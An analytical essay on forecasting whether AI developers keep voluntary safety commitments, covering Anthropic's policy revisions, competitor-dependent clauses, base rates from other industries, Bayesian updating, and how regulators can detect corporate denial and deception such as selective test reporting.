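Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says of the industry-wide recommendations that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The stated reason is that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

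Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy as keeping what had worked and improving the rest. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close outside observers thought the company had broken its commitments. The employee who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but conceded that the old policy had easily given the impression of a binding promise to pause and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

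Both sides have a point, because they are judging different things. Anthropic changed its policy openly, and it says it has not yet faced the situation that worried it, in which pausing alone would make the world less safe. Nobody has shown that it trained or released a model in breach of the pause rule while that rule was in force. But a regulator who relied on the promise in 2024 could no longer rely on it in 2026. For forecasting, the useful measure is whether a promise is still in force and being followed on a stated date, and by that measure Anthropic's pause pledge failed after 29 months.

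Counting amendments doesn't help much unless the analyst also records whether each one tightened or loosened the policy. Anthropic's policy has had nine versions. In April 2026 the company tightened it by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports. In May 2025 it had loosened the policy by no longer requiring its next security standard to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it applied that standard to a model for the first time. Anthropic said the dangers in question didn't warrant protection against insiders. A company might make such a change because an approaching deadline led it to reread a badly drafted rule, or because it was about to fall short of the rule.

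All 12 frameworks that METR compared include provisions for revising them, and the Seoul text allows signatories to change their approach if they explain why in public. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, but still lets them amend a framework if they publish the change and a justification. A company about to miss its own standard therefore has a new reason to rewrite the standard first, so future counts may show fewer breaches and more amendments even if companies are no more careful than before.

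Vague wording makes scoring harder still. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 weighted criteria to work out what 12 frameworks commit each company to do. If it takes that much interpretation to establish what a promise requires, two honest analysts will probably disagree about whether a company has broken it.

### Promises that depend on competitors

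Some frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor has weaker ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports that at least six of 13 published frameworks referred to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. The table shows the position in October 2025.

| Developer | When the clause appeared | What it provides |
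|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024 (a narrower one in September 2023) | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer has a high-risk model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025, partly removed that September | It may adjust security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
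| Meta | February 2025 | A model is critical only if the harm would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

Under OpenAI's conditions, it would have to confirm the facts rigorously, announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer and judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. The reasoning is partly sensible, since a terrorist who can already get help from one model gains little from a second. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can apply it reliably. A developer would have to know how capable a competitor's model is and how good its safeguards are, and companies often keep those details private. The reasoning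 also fails for accidents. If a model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, more users means more people harmed, whatever other companies do.

A developer that relaxes its safeguards under such a clause has technically kept its promise, so an analyst must decide in advance how to score that. The clauses also link the companies' behaviour, because one reckless release could lead several developers to lower their safeguards in the same month. Counting each as a separate failure would treat one event as several.

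A forecast for one company requires a forecast about its competitors. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a competitor releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards within two years. If the company has a 40% chance of keeping its safeguards in that case and 90% otherwise, its overall chance of keeping them is 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 90%, or 75%. An analyst who looked only at the company's own character might estimate 90%.

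Anthropic's 2026 policy rewrite changed what the company promises when it lacks evidence about its competitors. Under the old policy, Anthropic promised to keep its safeguards unless it found that another developer was being reckless, so the promise held by default. Under the new policy, it promises a delay only if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, or strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model has strong safety measures. Without such evidence, Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause, but it doesn't promise one.

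### Pledges in other industries

European carmakers promised in 1998 to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. The average fell from about 186 grams in 1995 to about 154 in 2008, and the European Union then passed binding limits. On a yes-or-no score, this is a failure, although the industry got about 70% of the way. American chemical companies adopted the Responsible Care code after the Bhopal disaster of 1984. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that companies that had adopted the code were reducing their pollution more slowly than those that had not.

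Food companies were much better at keeping their promises to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of campaign groups, reported in 2023 that companies had met 89% of the pledges due by the end of 2022. Campaigners like to report success, so the true figure may be lower. But they had named companies that fell behind and threatened them with protests, which gave the companies a strong reason to comply.

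These results vary too much for a single rate for voluntary commitments to be useful. An analyst should look for past promises that were about as expensive to keep and as easy to check as the one being assessed. Delaying a valuable model looks more like the carmakers' pledge, which would have meant selling fewer of the large, powerful cars that customers wanted, than like paying a little more for eggs. Wang and colleagues also note that voluntary measures often have no monitoring or penalties. If campaigners or customers punished AI companies as effectively as they punished food companies, the egg pledges would be a better comparison.

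### Founders and investors

A promise may also fail because the people who made it lose control of the company. Noam Wasserman studied 212 American start-ups for *The Founder's Dilemma* (2008). After three years, half of the founders were no longer chief executive, and fewer than a quarter led their companies' initial public offerings. This base rate covers departures rather than broken promises, and it applies less to founders who have kept voting control, as Mark Zuckerberg has at Meta.

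Examples of broken or abandoned promises are easy to find. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, WhatsApp's founders assured users that its approach to privacy would not change, but two years later it began sharing user data with Facebook. Etsy, an online marketplace, gave up its certification as a socially responsible company in 2017, after investors pressed for higher profits. OpenAI added a for-profit arm with capped returns in 2019 and removed the cap in 2025. By contrast, the drug maker Novo Nordisk listed its shares in 1974, and a foundation still controls more than three-quarters of the votes.

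Nobody seems to have counted how often founder-led firms keep such structures, and a list made from memory will include too many failures, as lists of intelligence estimates do when made the same way. I would use this reference class to decide what to look for, such as a need for capital or a new chief executive, but not to set a base rate.

### Estimating a rate from four cases

The pause pledges are the closest match to the promise in question, and all four that the Future of Life Institute examined had weakened. Laplace's rule adds one success and one failure to the count, so zero out of four pledges holding without being weakened becomes an estimated rate of one in six, or 17%. This estimate is very uncertain, since the rule's own assumptions leave a 5% chance that the true rate is above 45%.

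Adding the other four companies with halting conditions could change the estimate a lot. If all four had kept their pledges intact, the rule would give five in ten, or 50%. But most of them have probably never come close to the dangers that would make the pledge hard to keep, and an untested pledge is weak evidence of whether a pledge would survive a test. The four weakened pledges may also count as fewer than four independent cases, because the companies were watching one another. If they amount to only one, and the other four companies are left out, the rule gives 33%.

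A more general version of the rule lets an analyst combine a narrow class with a wide one:

(*k* + *m* × *r*) / (*n* + *m*)

The estimated probability is (*k* + *mr*)/(*n* + *m*), where *k* is the number of promises kept out of *n* in the narrow class, *r* is the rate in the wide class, and *m* is the number of narrow cases the wide rate counts as. Laplace's rule sets *r* at 50% and *m* at 2. If the wide rate is the 60% of Seoul signatories that published a framework, and the narrow class is the four pause pledges, none of which was kept, the estimate is 20% when *m* is 2, 36% when *m* is 6, and 50% when *m* is 20. Two analysts who disagree about the starting probability can then see that they disagree about *m*, which depends on how much publishing a framework resembles pausing.

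The analyst also shouldn't count a company's own record twice. Someone assessing Anthropic should leave the company out of the reference class, which makes the count zero out of three and the estimate 20%, and then treat the 2026 rewrite as evidence about Anthropic. Counting the rewrite in both places would make Anthropic look worse than its record justifies.

### When does the choice of class stop mattering?

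Suppose a developer promises today to delay any model above its danger threshold until outside evaluators approve the safeguards. Two analysts could reasonably start from different base rates when estimating the chance that the promise will still be in force, and followed, at the end of 2028. One might start from the Seoul frameworks (12 out of 20, or 59% under Laplace's rule) because they cover the most companies. The other might start from the pause pledges (17%) because they are the most similar promises.

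They then learn of several independent actions by the developer, each four times as likely if it will keep the promise as if it won't. One might be that it delayed a finished product while a competitor was launching. Bayes' rule gives:

| Actions observed | Combined likelihood ratio | Starting from 59% | Starting from 17% | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 59% | 17% | 42 |
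| One | 4 | 85% | 44% | 41 |
| Two | 16 | 96% | 76% | 20 |
| Three | 64 | 99% | 93% | 6 |

The first action hardly narrows the gap between the analysts. Three actions bring them within ten points of each other, but evidence this strong is rare. If each action were only 1.5 times as likely from a company that will keep its promise as from one that will break it, the analysts would need nine.

The two analysts may disagree about the base rate and still recommend the same decision. Suppose a regulator will inspect the developer less often if the chance of its keeping the promise is at least 75%. With no further evidence, both analysts would tell the regulator to keep inspecting as often as before. After two of the stronger actions, both would recommend fewer inspections. They disagree only when the combined likelihood ratio is between about 2 and 15. The regulator should therefore check whether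 the evidence falls in that range before spending time on the choice of class, though much of the evidence on AI companies probably does.

### A new case on 31 December 2026

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord had no dates at first, but the companies agreed to a timetable in early December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

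| What each company promised | Due |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

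Anyone who wants to add these promises to the record should write the scoring rules before the deadline, including whether having an existing safety team counts as forming one, and whether hiring an auditor requires a signed contract or just an announcement. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators working inside them, and might argue that they had already met the auditor commitment when they made it. The commitment on board meetings is only to "aim" to hold one, so a company could miss the date without breaking it.

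Meeting the December deadline would be weak evidence that a company will keep harder promises, since hiring an auditor is cheap for companies of this size and the White House is watching. If a company that would keep a harder promise has a 98% chance of meeting the deadline, and one that wouldn't has a 90% chance, meeting it would raise a 59% estimate that the company would keep such a promise to only 61%. Missing it would lower the estimate to 22%. Whether a company publishes an audit that criticises it would be a much better test, but the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish.

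## How can analysts allow for denial and deception?

A developer that knows what outsiders look for can hide some of it and fake the rest. Denial is keeping true information from an observer, such as by saying nothing about a failed safety test. Deception is leading an observer to believe something false, such as by announcing that the model passed. Godson and Wirtz, in *Strategic Denial and Deception*, use a single term for both, meaning the mix of information operations a nation uses to pursue its aims. Denial makes deception easier, because people believe a false story more readily when they can't see the evidence against it.

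Ordinary secrecy can look like denial and deception from outside. Every developer keeps secrets from competitors and thieves, which also keeps information from regulators and journalists as a side effect. An observer can sometimes tell the difference by removing the innocent reason for secrecy. If a company says it can't publish a test result because competitors would learn from it, a regulator can offer to read the result in confidence at the company's office. A company worried only about competitors would have little reason to refuse.

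An observer can also reach a false belief without anyone intending it. *Stratagem* (Whaley, 1969), a study of surprise in war, counts an act as deception only if someone meant to mislead. Winston Churchill argued throughout the Second World War for attacking Germany through the Mediterranean, and Germany kept troops in the Balkans until the end of the war in case of a landing that never came. Apart from one feint against Greece in 1943, Whaley could not tell whether the British had encouraged this fear on purpose.

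### Why deception feeds existing beliefs

In *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, Heuer (1981) concluded from experiments on perception and judgment that it is much easier to strengthen a belief than to change it. People fit new information into the picture they already have, and when it arrives a little at a time, no single report seems important enough to change that picture. A deceiver who tells people what they expect to hear therefore needs little evidence, and the deception can survive leaks. During the Second World War, British intelligence controlled a number of German spies and tried to expose one of them as a traitor to make the others look more trustworthy, but the Germans went on believing in him however blatantly he behaved.

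Whaley studied 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. According to Heuer, deception succeeded in 91% of the cases in which someone tried it, and 79% of the cases exploited what the victim already believed. Whaley's own table shows surprise in 49 of 56 deceptions, or 88%. The victims had some warning in every case. Even the British, who were masters of deception, kept fearing a German invasion for more than a year after Hitler had cancelled it.

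These success rates are probably too high. Whenever a source mentioned surprise, Whaley searched hard for signs of deception, and a deception that fooled nobody is less likely to have left a record. His 68 cases also exclude operations with neither surprise nor deception, so they can't show how often attackers would have achieved surprise without deception. An army needs its false story to last only until the attack, whereas a developer that misleads a regulator may have to maintain one for years while employees come and go.

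India's nuclear tests of May 1998 show how denial and an existing belief can together mislead analysts. In 1995 American satellites had photographed preparations at the test site, and the US ambassador had shown Indian officials the evidence. India didn't test that year, but it learned what the satellites could see. In 1998 its engineers worked mostly at night and put heavy equipment back in its usual place before morning, and its scientists wore army uniforms. The governing party had said in its election manifesto that it would exercise the option to introduce nuclear weapons. American officials doubted that it would follow through, because they thought India had too much to lose. The official American review blamed this partly on mirror-imaging.

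A regulator who tells a company which clue gave it away may be teaching it what to hide next time. But a regulator can't keep everything secret, because companies need to know what the rules require.

Observers of AI developers hold different beliefs, and a company can exploit these beliefs with very little effort. Someone who thinks AI progress is about to stall will not ask many questions of a developer that has made a large advance and says nothing about it. Someone who admires a company's caution may attribute a delay to caution, even if the company was short of chips.

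### What is a sign worth if some developers fake it?

Suppose a developer publishes a reassuring safety report. In this invented example, a careful developer would publish one 90% of the time, and a careless developer that made no effort to hide its carelessness would do so 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 20%, or 4.5.

Suppose half the careless developers fake the report, and succeed as often as careful developers produce a real one. The probability that a careless developer produces a report rises to 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20%, or 55%, and the ratio falls to about 1.6. If all of them fake it, the ratio is 1 and the report doesn't help analysts tell careful developers from careless ones.

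| Share of careless developers that fake the report | Probability of a report from a careless developer | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the developer is careful, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 4.5 | 82% |
| One in ten | 27% | 3.3 | 77% |
| Half | 55% | 1.6 | 62% |
| All | 90% | 1 | 50% |

The absence of a report remains informative for longer. If half of the careless developers fake one, 45% of all careless developers still publish nothing, compared with 10% of careful ones. Seeing no report would then lower the probability that the developer is careful from 50% to 18%.

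More reports of the same kind don't help an analyst tell a careful developer from one that is faking care. An analyst who starts with a 50% chance that the developer is careful, 25% that it is openly careless and 25% that it is faking would put the chance that it is careful at 62% after one report and 66% after two. That figure can never pass 67%, because the reports can rule out only open carelessness. To go higher, the analyst needs evidence that a faker would struggle to produce.

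### Can ACH detect deception?

A matrix with one column for "careful" and another for "careless" leaves out the developer that is careless but pretends to be careful. Analysts can add a third column for it, but the inconsistency score can't distinguish that developer from one that really is careful, because a good deception is consistent with all the reassuring evidence.

Stech and Elsässer (2004), in *Midway Revisited*, worried that ACH could even make analysts easier to deceive. They thought it encouraged people to ask how likely a hypothesis is given the evidence, without asking how often the same evidence would appear if the hypothesis were false. A deceiver can exploit this by producing evidence that usually accompanies one plan but can also appear without it. For example, krypton gas can come from enriching uranium or from testing oil pipelines, but they added that a country with no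 nuclear programme might also release it on purpose, as a cheap way to frighten its neighbours.

ACH-CD, a counter-deception version of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), adds hypotheses in which the other side is hiding or faking something, plus one labelled "Other". For each item of evidence, the analyst estimates how likely it would be if a hypothesis were true and how likely if it were false. Software then combines these estimates in a Bayesian network and calculates which observations would shift the assessment most. Those observations are the most worth checking, because a deceiver must hide or imitate them. For example, a developer secretly training a far larger model would have to hide its use of electricity and chips, but would not need to change what it posts on its blog.

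Stech and Elsässer illustrated the method with the Battle of Midway in June 1942. Japan planned to seize Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific, and expected to surprise the US fleet. But the Americans had pieced together most of the plan, largely by breaking Japanese codes. They used false radio traffic to suggest that their aircraft carriers were still in the South Pacific, then ambushed the Japanese fleet and sank four of its carriers. The table shows how the evidence available to Japan changes the probabilities in Stech and Elsässer's network.

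| What the Americans might do | Starting probability | April | May | 3 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be surprised, then send carriers to retake Midway | 70% | 69% | 29% | under 2% |
| Be surprised and let Japan have Midway | 20% | 20% | 1% | under 1% |
| Wait near Midway in ambush | 9% | 10% | 70% | 98% |
| Something else | 1% | 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

Going from 9% to 98% requires a combined likelihood ratio of about 500, which is very large for a handful of ambiguous naval reports. The two researchers chose the starting probabilities and estimated the likelihoods sixty years later, knowing how the battle had ended. When they counted the items of evidence instead, the result was nearly even. Nine items favoured an ambush and seven counted against it, while eight favoured the response that Japan expected and nine counted against it. The example shows that Japan had grounds for suspicion,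 but it doesn't show that a Japanese analyst using the method would have predicted the ambush. A proper test would give analysts a mixture of cases with and without deception, and not tell them which were which.

The most interesting clue was a conflict between radio intercepts, which indicated that the American carriers were in the South Pacific, and reports from Japanese scouts, who had not seen any there since 17 May. Stech and Elsässer suggest that Japan could have pretended to attack New Guinea or Australia to see whether the carriers appeared. The idea comes from R. V. Jones, a British wartime intelligence scientist who recommended experiments that would force an enemy to reveal more. A regulator could similarly ask a developer, without notice, for the complete records of one randomly chosen safety test. An honest company with untidy records might do badly too, so the regulator should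 first find out how long such a request normally takes.

#### Who is doing the deceiving?

Stech and Elsässer distinguish deception planned by the other side from a fault in a single source, such as a broken sensor or an agent who invents stories for money. One false report may look the same in both cases, but planned deception should produce a consistent pattern across many events and sources, while unrelated faults should not.

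An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball arrived in Germany in 1999 and said that he had worked on mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. He had made up these claims, which *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* describes as the basis for significant evidence behind the 2003 invasion. German intelligence passed on his reports but did not let American analysts question him before the war. He said in 2011 that he had lied to help bring down Saddam Hussein. The Iraqi government, which was widely suspected of deception, was telling the truth when it denied having such laboratories.

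A former employee of an AI company may exaggerate because of a grudge, and an investor may exaggerate to raise the share price, without the company having planned any deception. Analysts who discover such an exaggeration should redo the assessment without that person's claims. Heuer cites experiments in which people held on to an impression after learning that the evidence for it was false, so remembering to distrust the source may not be enough. A written matrix is useful because the analyst can delete the rows for those claims and see what the remaining evidence supports.

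### Four checklists

Heuer and Randolph Pherson, another former CIA officer, later published four checklists for detecting deception. The checklists cover the other side's motive, its past practice, the vulnerability of the analyst's sources and the quality of the evidence. The questions below adapt them to a developer's report that its new model has passed a safety test.

| Checklist | Questions about the developer's report |
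|---|---|
| Motive, opportunity and means | What would the developer gain if a regulator believed the report? Does it control what the regulator sees? What would it lose if someone exposed it? |
| Past practice | Has it published misleading results before? Were the circumstances similar? |
| Vulnerability of sources | Do the testers depend on the developer for money, access or data? Did they test the model that customers will use? |
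| Quality of evidence | Do the raw results support the summary? Do other sources agree? Is a result missing that an honest report would include? |

The first checklist rarely helps analysts tell developers apart, because almost every developer would gain if a regulator believed a favorable report. Analysts can learn more by asking what a company would lose if caught. A developer that could lose its government contracts has a stronger reason to be honest than one facing a small fine.

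Past practice provides a biased base rate for deception. Undetected deceptions are missing from the record, which makes deception look rarer than it is. But Heuer warned that people remember famous deceptions and forget the many occasions when nobody deceived anyone, so they may overestimate how common deception is. An analyst should therefore count the honest reports a company has published as well as the misleading ones.

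The checklist on sources would have given the American analysts reason to doubt Curveball, since they couldn't question him and had little independent information about him. The checklist on evidence takes the most work but is also the most likely to turn up something diagnostic.

Experience with one kind of deception may not carry over to another. *Toward Practical Cyber Counter Deception* argues that analysts with more training in detecting deception may be less suited to detecting it in computer networks, where the techniques for physical deception don't apply. It proposes questions for them to ask as part of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). An analyst experienced in spotting dummy tanks may likewise need an engineer's help to spot a misleading benchmark.

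Whaley noticed that when intelligence analysts identified a dummy tank or gun, they subtracted it from their count of real ones and did nothing else with it. He suggested mapping the fakes, since their pattern might reveal what the enemy wanted people to believe. An analyst could map a developer's omissions and misleading claims in the same way. If the company were open about most subjects but vague whenever someone asked how far AI had automated its research, the pattern would indicate what it was protecting. The analyst still would not know whom the company was protecting it from, because competitors want that information as much as regulators do.

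### What do AI developers withhold?

Developers often have models that the public hasn't seen. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, it released ChatGPT, which ran on a weaker model, so anyone who judged the company's abilities from ChatGPT that winter would have underestimated them. OpenAI said it had spent the time testing GPT-4 and making it safer. The effect was denial, but there is no sign that OpenAI was trying to make people think it had nothing better. An unreleased model becomes stronger evidence of deception if the company describes its public model as its best, or tells a regulator that it has no other.

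Sometimes publishing a finding would be dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government that they had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026), the companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards so that their models would not help people develop new attacks. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this work, but the joint statement did not announce a pause.

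Scoring developers by how much they publish would penalize both companies for this, although a careful company would be expected to keep such findings quiet. Telling the government is more informative, because a company that only wanted to exploit the discovery would have had less reason to do so. But outsiders can't check that the threat isn't immediate, and a company could also use a real danger as an excuse to hide something unrelated. A regulator with the right security clearance could ask for a list of what the restriction covers.

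The terms of a restrictive staff agreement can help analysts judge its purpose. A promise to keep technical secrets protects the company from competitors, but a promise never to criticise the company or a rule that discourages people from speaking to regulators does not. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had unlawfully discouraged staff from reporting to the authorities. OpenAI had begun releasing former employees from its ban on criticism that May, after the terms became public. Such terms might have come from executives with something to hide, or from lawyers who copied the most protective wording they could find. If executives kept the terms after someone had explained their effect, that would be stronger evidence of an intent to conceal.

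#### Selective test results

A company can mislead people using only true results. In April 2025 Meta advertised its new Llama 4 model with a high score on LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers without knowing which model wrote them. The score came from an "experimental chat version," not the model people could download, which ranked far lower when the site tested it. Meta had mentioned that the version was experimental, so careful readers could have noticed. Researchers later counted 27 versions that Meta had tried privately on the site before the launch.

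Selective publication can remove most of a test result's value as evidence, even when every published statement is true. Suppose that a safe model passes a certain kind of test 90% of the time and a dangerous one passes 20% of the time, so a single pass has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 in favor of safety. If the developer runs ten independent tests and publishes only one pass, a safe model is almost certain to provide it. A dangerous model fails all ten tests only about 11% of the time (0.8^10), so it provides a pass to publish the other 89% of the time. The likelihood ratio therefore falls to about 1.1.

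The developer can remedy this by naming the tests in advance and publishing all the results. If some results would help terrorists, it can still say how many tests it ran and how many the model failed.

### When suspicion explains everything

Analysts who are alert to deception can go wrong by seeing it where there is none. Whaley found ten cases in which the victim of an attack obtained what appeared to be detailed plans for it beforehand. The victims believed all five sets of plans that were fake and dismissed four of the five genuine sets as fake. Ten cases are too few for a reliable rate, but nine errors suggest that the victims weren't distinguishing real plans from false ones. They were probably judging the plans by whether they fitted what they expected.

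When President Sadat of Egypt announced in November 1977 that he would visit Jerusalem, Israeli military intelligence thought he was most likely covering preparations for another war. It had reason to be wary, since he had fooled it in 1973. But Sadat was sincere, and Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in 1979.

Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet intelligence officer, defected to the United States in 1964. Some CIA officers thought that Moscow had sent him, and the agency locked him up for more than three years before deciding that he was a genuine defector. Heuer uses the case to show that almost any evidence can fit a theory of deception. An analyst who suspects a defector can take an accurate story as a sign that the enemy prepared him well, and mistakes as a sign that he is lying.

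Suspecting deception can also lead analysts to believe a lie. Curveball described trucks driving in and out of a building at one site, but satellite photographs showed a wall blocking the way. According to the presidential commission that investigated the failure, analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to deceive them. Because they believed Iraq was deceptive, they discounted the best evidence that Curveball's story was false.

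Heuer argued that telling analysts to be more alert to deception often just makes them distrust all their evidence, so they rely on what they already believed. When they look for evidence to discard as fake, they pick whatever doesn't fit those beliefs. In Whitesmith's experiment, the possibility that a source was lying influenced judgments of credibility more than any other factor, which suggests that a hint of dishonesty can easily dominate an assessment.

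Bayes' rule limits how much a reassuring sign should raise an analyst's suspicion. If careful developers publish a reassuring report 90% of the time, even fakers who always publish one are only slightly more likely to do so. The report could lower the probability that a developer is careful from 50% to 47% at most. So an analyst who says of a common reassuring sign "that's exactly what they would want us to think" has given a reason to ignore it, but hardly any reason to change the assessment.

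Some evidence favours deception because honest actors rarely produce it. Jones recommended checking whether figures vary as much as they normally do, as well as whether their average looks right. Real test scores vary slightly between runs. If 5% of honest reports and 40% of faked ones showed identical scores every time, finding identical scores would multiply the odds that a report was faked by eight.

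Analysts tend to underrate muddle as an alternative to deception. Heuer pointed out that deception is a satisfying explanation because it makes confusing events look orderly and planned. He also found that CIA specialists on the Soviet Union explained Soviet behaviour by the situation and Chinese behaviour by the nature of the Chinese, while specialists on China did the reverse. People who know one AI company well may likewise excuse its contradictions as the result of a rushed launch, but see deception in the same contradictions at a competitor.

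An analyst can guard against these mistakes by giving the deception hypothesis a probability at the start and writing down what would count against it. If nothing could count against it, the hypothesis makes no predictions, and further evidence shouldn't raise its probability.

### What makes faking harder?

A deceiver has to keep every source the observer can see consistent with the false story. Some sources are hard to falsify because the deceiver also uses them for other purposes. Whaley noted that the Soviet leadership used the press to pass instructions to its own officials, so it could plant false information there only occasionally without confusing them. A developer faces the same problem with instructions to its engineers and technical guides for its customers. If its public statements and its guides disagree, the guides are usually the better evidence.

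Volkswagen deceived regulators for years by controlling a source of evidence they relied on. Software in its diesel cars recognised the official laboratory test and reduced emissions while it ran, so repeating the test would not have exposed the deception. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of two Volkswagens on ordinary roads and found that one emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

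Suppose a careful developer has a 90% chance of looking good in each of three independent sources: its own publications, an outside evaluation and tests that customers run themselves. For a developer that is only pretending to be careful, the chances are 90%, 50% and 30%. If a developer looks good in all three, the combined likelihood ratio is (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3), or 5.4, in favor of it being careful. Three of the developer's own publications would give a ratio of 1. The gain disappears if the sources aren't independent, for instance because the evaluator (even one embedded in the company) and the customers rely on data that the developer selected.

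#### Whistleblowers

Employees are a source that a company can't fully control, and a deception is harder to keep secret when more of them know about it. The table gives the chance that at least one of those who know speaks out within a year, assuming each decides independently.

| Chance that each person speaks out in a year | 5 people know | 50 people know | Likelihood ratio of a year's silence, if 50 would know |
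|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (restrictive agreements) | 0.5% | 5% | 1.05 |
| 2% | 10% | 64% | 2.7 |
| 5% (strong legal protection) | 23% | 92% | 13 |

The last column compares an honest company, about which nobody would make such an accusation, with one where 50 people know of a deception. If staff are too frightened to talk, their silence is almost no evidence of honesty. If the law protects them well, a year of silence would raise the probability that the company is honest from 50% to 93%. Protecting whistleblowers therefore helps an honest company too, because it makes their silence more convincing.

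The calculation is optimistic because colleagues influence one another and may all stay quiet for the same reason. A company can also share a secret with five people instead of 50. Developers already have a good reason to do that, since each extra person who knows might leak it to a competitor.

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing employees for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities, if those employees work on the most serious risks. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. An engineer on another team who noticed the danger would not get these protections, though older laws protect employees who report illegal conduct.

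Whistleblowers can be mistaken or dishonest, as the informant Curveball was. Legal protection makes it safer for them to speak but doesn't guarantee that their claims are true. An investigator should ask whether the person saw the events directly, and look for records that would exist if the account were right. Two employees who heard the same rumour count as one source, but an employee's account and a computer log that the employee could not have altered count as two.

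## What works better than the method alone?

In the experiment where ACH failed to help British analysts identify a man's tribe, simple arithmetic made their answers much more accurate. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%, which cut the average error by 35%, from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 0.09, 61% below the original. An organisation can take both steps after its analysts have finished, whatever method they used, as long as they gave their probabilities as numbers.

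### Making the probabilities add up

Exactly one of the four hypotheses about the man's tribe is true, so their probabilities must sum to 1. Suppose an analyst gives them 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which sum to 1.2. A correction known as coherentization replaces these numbers with the closest set that does sum to 1:

1. Subtract 1 from the total to find the excess: 1.2 − 1 = 0.2.
2. Divide the excess equally among the hypotheses: 0.2 / 4 = 0.05.
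3. Subtract that share from each probability, leaving 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25.

"Closest" means the shortest straight-line distance when each set of four numbers is treated as a point in four-dimensional space. Here that distance is √(4 × 0.05²), or 0.1. Taking the whole 0.2 off one hypothesis would also bring the total to 1, but it would move the answer twice as far. If subtracting an equal share would make a probability negative, that probability becomes zero and the rest comes off the other hypotheses.

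A simpler correction is to divide each probability by the total, which gives 0.17, 0.25, 0.33 and 0.25. In the experiment, its average error was slightly lower, at 0.13 instead of 0.15. It also keeps the odds between any two hypotheses the same, which makes sense if the analyst has used Bayes' rule to calculate them. But the experiment had only one problem with one set of correct answers, so it isn't enough to establish which correction is better in general.

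Neither correction changes the order of the hypotheses. An analyst who thought the wrong tribe was most likely will still think so afterwards.

The totals were too high partly because people tend to give more probability to a list of specific possibilities than to the general possibility that contains them. Two of the four tribes were friendly and two were hostile. When the same analysts gave probabilities for "friendly" and "hostile", the two numbers added up to almost 100% on average.

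The same thing could easily happen with an AI company. An analyst might put the chance that the company will drop a safety promise next year at 50%. Asked separately for the chance that it will do so mainly because of a rival's launch, pressure from investors or a new chief executive, the analyst might say 30% each time, which adds up to 90%. An analyst who listed only the three scenarios might never notice the contradiction, but one who also estimates the overall chance can see it and decide which figures to change.

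### Averaging several analysts

People who agree about the evidence can still reach different conclusions for trivial reasons. Suppose three analysts using ACH agree that five items of evidence count mildly against hypothesis A and that three items count more strongly against hypothesis B. All three give A five ratings of −1, for a score of −5. But they disagree about how strong evidence must be to deserve a −2. The first gives B three ratings of −2, the second gives it two ratings of −2 and one of −1, and the third gives it three ratings of −1. B therefore scores −6, −5 or −3, so the first analyst prefers A, the second has a tie and the third prefers B. (Mandel and colleagues, who devised the example, report the first and third rankings the wrong way round.)

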